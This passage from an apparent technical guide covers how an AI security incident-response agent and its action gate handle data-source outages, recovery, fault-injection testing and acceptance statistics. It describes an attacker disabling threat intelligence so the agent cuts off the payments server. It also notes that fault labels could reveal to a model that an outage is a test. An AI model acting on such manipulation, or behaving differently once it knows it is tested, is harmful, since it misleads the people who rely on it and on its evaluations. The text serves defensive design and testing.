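That is just below the server's threshold of 0.89, so the agent should still wait. But if the service were down during 5.4% of attacks instead of 5%, the probability would reach 0.89, slightly above the unrounded threshold, and the agent would isolate the server. A company would need records of about 3,000 attacks to bring the standard error of that rate down to 0.4 percentage points, so the calculation is too sensitive to errors in the rate to justify an automatic isolation.

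If the provider's customers worldwide have lost the service, an attacker targeting the company is unlikely to be the cause, and the probability should stay near 0.6. If only one machine has stopped sending logs, interference is more plausible. The agent must not count the same outage as separate evidence for every alert, or a routine fault at the provider would make 40 unrelated alerts look five times as suspicious.

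An attacker could exploit an agent that gains authority during an outage. The attacker could make the payments server look suspicious, then disable threat intelligence to get the agent to cut off the company's payments. An outage can justify a faster review, but the gate's rules should not become more permissive.

### Recovery

When the service returns, the agent should not carry out the blocked requests as they stand. Suppose that at 22:10 it asked to block an attacker's address, and the gate refused because only threat intelligence could tie the address to malware. The following then happens:

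| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The attacker stops renting the server, and the cloud provider takes back the address |
| 06:00 | The provider gives the address to the company's payroll supplier |
| 09:00 | The threat-intelligence service recovers |

If the agent replays its old request at 09:00, it blocks the payroll supplier. The attacker has already left, so the block prevents no damage.

Every blocked request needs an expiry time, perhaps one hour for an address and four hours for a machine. An expired request must leave the alert open, or the outage would close alerts by default. The agent then investigates the alert again and makes a new request if the evidence still supports one.

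Repeating the threat-intelligence lookup may not be enough to protect the supplier. The service could still return the previous night's reports, which were accurate at the time but describe the address's former user. The wrapper would label the answer fresh because it arrived at 09:00. The gate should therefore check the date of the latest report as well as the time of the lookup, and whether the supplier's domain name now points to the address.

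The costs may have changed as well. Suppose the address that the payments server contacted still has the same owner, and the recovered service reports a hit. The probability of an attack is 0.96, taking into account that the smaller service found nothing earlier. If the server handles most payments in the morning, a needless isolation might now cost $800,000, which raises the threshold for isolation to 0.94. Isolation is still justified, but the agent needs fresh records from the server to confirm that the earlier evidence still holds.

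The agent should also revisit decisions that people made without the data. If an analyst dismissed an alert during the outage and the service now links the address to malware, the agent should reopen the case.

A three-hour outage that blocks 40 actions an hour leaves 120 waiting when the source returns. If the agent can process 60 actions an hour and 40 new ones arrive each hour, it needs six hours to clear the backlog. Processing them faster could overload the recovering service, as Google's restarting programs overloaded their shared database in June 2025.

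The gate should also limit how many actions the agent takes at first, in case the restored service gives wrong answers. It could allow five, wait for an analyst to check the results, and then raise the limit. The agent should start with the requests where further delay would do the most harm, so it should handle the payments server before older but less urgent cases. If the service fails again, the gate blocks the remaining actions that depend on it, and their expiry timers keep running.

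## Testing the design with deliberate outages

Outages are rare, so a mistake in the rules for missing data can go unnoticed until an attack happens during an outage. A company can find such mistakes earlier by causing outages itself, first in an isolated copy of its systems and later, cautiously, in the live ones. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) says the main reason to inject faults on purpose is that testers can control and repeat them.

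### Choosing incidents and building the copy

The test needs past incidents for which the company knows what happened and what the right response was. Few such incidents are public because real incident records are proprietary, as *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) points out, so most companies will have to use their own closed cases.

Google efficiently collects the right answers. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, when an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a record of the exact fix, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. A SOC could likewise ask the analyst who closes a case which action was right. Closed cases leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so the testers should add simulated ones. They should also include plenty of harmless cases, because they can't detect needless isolations by testing only with attacks.

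In the isolated copy, the agent, the wrappers and the action gate run their production code, while stand-ins replace the outside sources and the tools that change systems. The stand-in endpoint tool accepts an isolation command, records it and reports success. The stand-in sources repeat the answers the real ones gave during the incident. If the agent queried the live threat-intelligence service instead, it might receive reports written after the attack.

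The copy should also be realistic. Barnes found during development that models were less likely to take containment actions when the evidence lacked realistic details about its origin and reliability. An unrealistic copy could therefore make an agent seem more cautious than it is.

### Making one source fail

The testers run each incident without a fault, then repeat it with one source failing. For threat intelligence, the six faults could work like this:

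| Fault | What the stand-in source does |
|---|---|
| Timeout | Holds every reply for longer than the five-second limit |
| Error | Returns a temporary server fault |
| Quota refusal | Refuses the request and gives a waiting time |
| Stale data | Returns a genuine report that has passed its expiry time |
| Empty reply | Reports success but returns no results for any address |
| Plausible default | Returns a clean score for every address |

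The fault must occur between the source and the wrapper, or the test will bypass the code that labels failures. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can already inject delays, timeouts and rate limits into tool calls, and it labels each fault in the run's trace. The model must not see these trace labels, because they could reveal that the outage is a test. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects wrong content, delays and badly formed data where the agent calls its tools.

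Testers also need proof that each fault occurred. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected faults into software that carries out agents' actions, such as adding an alert or updating a ticket. In 500 of the trials on each of two platforms, Xu couldn't confirm from the records whether the software had lost or delayed a response as planned. Xu counted those results as unknown and ran another set of trials with better records.

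Empty replies and plausible defaults are the hardest faults to handle because the wrapper can't detect them from a single reply. If the asset inventory lists every machine as an ordinary workstation, the gate will accept the record as fresh and may let the agent isolate the payments server. Before any isolation, the gate could look up the payments server and check that the inventory still lists it correctly, rather than rely on hourly known-answer tests.

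*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests wrong but plausible answers separately from faults that software can detect. An outage test should also report the two separately, because good results on timeouts could hide poor results on false values.

### Two failed sources and a failed gate

Five sources form ten pairs. Testing each pair with one type of fault and ten actions adds 100 runs, while testing every combination of faults would take 3,600. The testers can start with pairs that share a supplier or a cloud platform.

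Testing a source and its substitute together matters because they may not fail independently. Suppose threat intelligence is down 1% of the time and its substitute 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down 0.02% of the time. If the substitute fails whenever the main service does, both are down 1% of the time, 50 times as often. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, and advises treating such failures as possibly linked until a test with both parts degraded shows otherwise.

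The testers should then crash the gate, delay its replies and make it return invalid ones. In each case, remediation should stop while permitted reads and hand-offs continue.

A crash just after the gate sends a command needs its own test because it may be unclear whether the command took effect. In 100 such trials, Xu's full system found out every time by checking the target system. A version without that check left all 100 outcomes uncertain. Three simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. Isolating a machine twice does little harm, but repeating a 15-minute block could restart its timer, extending the block without counting as a renewal.

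### Six measures

| Measure | How to count it | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent actions wrongly executed | Runs in which the rules required a block or a limit, but the stand-in tool recorded the full action | Too open |
| Independent actions wrongly blocked | Runs in which the missing data could not change the decision, but the gate refused a justified action | Too closed |
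| Alerts wrongly closed | Alerts the agent closed without positive evidence of a harmless cause | Too open |
| Unsupported statements | Statements in the findings that the retrieved records don't prove | Too open: the agent filled gaps with guesses |
| Time to hand-off | Time from the alert until a person receives the findings, the failed sources and the blocked actions | Endless retries or a broken hand-off |
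| Containment delay | Extra time before somebody contains a real attack, compared with the run without a fault | Too closed, or too few analysts |

The first two measures, wrongly executed dependent actions and blocked independent actions, have to appear together because an agent can avoid every error of the first kind by refusing everything and every error of the second kind by doing everything. In Xu's experiment, the fail-open version let through all 100 actions that lacked valid authorisation, while the fail-closed version let through none. The fail-closed version also blocked none of 1,000 valid actions, but those trials contained no faults, so they don't measure how often a similar system would block independent actions during an outage.

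Testers should count the agent's actions from the stand-in tool's records, because the agent's software can be wrong about what it has done. Xu kept a separate record at the target system for this reason.

Containment delay can be misleading if it is measured only for attacks that were contained. In Canale's simulation of responses to 73 attack cases, the median time was 8.9 minutes when the model contained threats on its own and 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But the model contained only 17 attacks, while the reviewers contained 32. A fairer measure is the share of all attacks contained within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes.

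Averages can also hide damage to individual findings. Wang and colleagues compared reports based on full logs with reports based on endpoint logs alone. The share of provable attacker actions that the reports supported was only 1.6 percentage points lower with endpoint logs. But of the actions that the full-log reports supported and endpoint logs could still prove, 35.5% were no longer supported in the endpoint-only reports. Those reports offset most of this loss by supporting other actions that the full-log reports had not. Testers should therefore compare each outage run with the normal run of the same incident, one finding at a time.

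### What 300 clean runs establish

Five sources, six faults and ten actions give 300 runs. Suppose the agent wrongly executes no dependent action in any of them. If the true rate of wrongful execution is r, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, r is 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and warned that a complication absent from a series of operations could still happen.

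The 1% figure is too optimistic for this grid, partly because many of the runs could not have produced a wrongful execution. The earlier table of rules blocks or limits the action in 19 of the 40 combinations of action and source. If the fifth source follows the same pattern, only about 140 of the 300 runs test a restriction. With 140 clean runs, the upper limit is 2.1%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the testers use one incident for each action and repeat it with 30 combinations of source and fault. An agent that handles an incident well once will probably handle it well again, so the repeats add less information than new incidents would. A standard correction for repeated measurements divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per incident and ρ measures how similar their results are. Even if all 300 runs tested a restriction,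 the limits would be roughly:

| Similarity between runs of one incident (ρ) | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 1 (always the same) | 10 | 25.9% |

Xu's study recorded 7,513 trials on each platform but drew them from only 24 cases, and the 100 authorisation trials covered just six. Xu warns against reading the results as evidence from hundreds of independent cases.

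A fixed grid also gives every fault equal weight, although some faults are more common than others in real outages. Suppose quota refusals from threat intelligence account for 40% of the cases that an outage affects. The grid devotes ten runs to them, and ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. That fault alone could cause a wrongful execution in 10.4% of all affected cases. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to split cases into groups, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight it by how often the group occurs in use. The company's outage records can supply the weights, although a short record makes them uncertain.

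It is better to run 300 different incidents with one fault each, with the faults chosen in proportion to real outages, than to run ten incidents 30 times each. A company with only 60 suitable incidents should accept that 60 clean runs give an upper limit of 4.9% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

The gate is ordinary code, so a computer can check every decision instead of a sample. For each type of machine, five sources with eight evidence states each give 32,768 combinations, or 327,680 decisions for ten actions. This check confirms that the code matches the table of rules, but it can't find a mistake in the table, so someone who did not write the rules should work out the right responses to the test incidents.

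*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that even at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average and at least one with 99.3% probability. It also warns against counting actions that a person approved. If the reviewer was rejecting the bad requests, a clean record is evidence of the reviewer's reliability rather than the agent's.

### Chaos engineering

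Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a system, often in production, to test whether it can handle the failure. It grew out of the Simian Army, a set of tools that Netflix used to cause failures in its own production systems. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement of the method, lists "improper fallback settings when a service is unavailable" among the weaknesses to look for. An experimenter chooses a measure of normal behaviour, predicts that it will stay the same, introduces a realistic fault, and compares the affected group with a control group.

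The method needs some adaptation for agents, because an incident-response agent can keep running through an outage and still wrongly close every alert. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) observes that chaos tools check whether a system survives a fault, while separate tests evaluate agents.

No published account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an outage drill for a security agent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies chaos engineering to language-model agents in several fields and says it is the first to do so systematically. VentureBeat's *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently and wrongly* argues for such testing in general. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google tests its operations agents every night on recent incidents and gives credit only for exactly the right action, but they don't mention making the agents'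 data sources fail. A company that runs an enrichment drill will therefore have no published results to compare with its own.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* prefers experiments on production traffic, because systems behave differently under real conditions. It also requires the experimenter to limit the harm. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* cites the Chernobyl disaster, which began with a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps, as an extreme example of the harm a test can cause.

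A security team can start by running a second copy of the agent that receives live alerts but sends its commands to stand-in tools. The team cuts off threat intelligence for that copy only, while the production agent works normally as the control. This tests the agent on current alerts without putting the company's systems at risk.

The next drill could cut the production agent off from the service for one alert in ten, for 15 minutes on a well-staffed afternoon. Analysts keep their own access to the service and watch the affected alerts, and anyone can end the drill if a serious attack appears. Unlike a replay, this drill shows whether hand-offs reach the right people and how long approval takes.

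### Acceptance checklist

Srivastava advises setting the highest acceptable failure rate before the test. If the upper limit from the results is above that rate, the question remains unresolved, even if every run was clean. Nobody has yet shown that Srivastava's method improves decisions, but this rule stops a company from choosing a standard that its agent has already met. The figures below are examples to adjust before testing starts:

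- The gate makes the right decision for every combination of evidence states.
- The agent wrongly executes no dependent action in at least 299 runs that test a restriction, each based on a different incident.
- The gate allows at least 95% of justified independent actions.
- The agent closes no alert because of a failed lookup.
- A person checks a sample of findings and finds no unsupported statement that would change a decision.
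- Every hand-off arrives within two minutes and lists the failed sources and blocked actions.
- Software detects empty replies and false default values before the agent acts on them.
- When the gate is down, remediation stops but findings still reach an analyst.
- Analysts reject wrong requests that the testers have planted in a queue as long as a real outage would produce.

The 299 runs would establish an upper bound of just under 1% on the rate. An upper bound of 0.1% would require 2,995 runs, so a company that can't collect that many incidents should not claim such a low rate.

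### When to test again

Srivastava proposes recording which components each test result depends on, so that a change invalidates only the results it affects. For an incident-response agent, the main changes are:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | The incident replays, including hand-offs and unsupported statements |
| New tool or permission | The dependence test for each new action, and every run that could use it |
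| New data supplier or interface | All six faults for that source, and every pair that includes it |
| New wrapper or gate code | The full check of the gate's decisions, the replays and the gate failures |
| A machine's new role or a new cost of downtime | The dependence test for the affected actions |
| Fewer analysts or different working hours | The approval queue and containment delay |

A supplier may change a hosted model or a data format without telling its customers. Running a small set of outage tests every night, similar to Google's nightly tests, could catch such a change within a day. Small changes can also add up, and Srivastava's scheme does not model this, so the company should repeat the full test on a fixed schedule, such as every six months.
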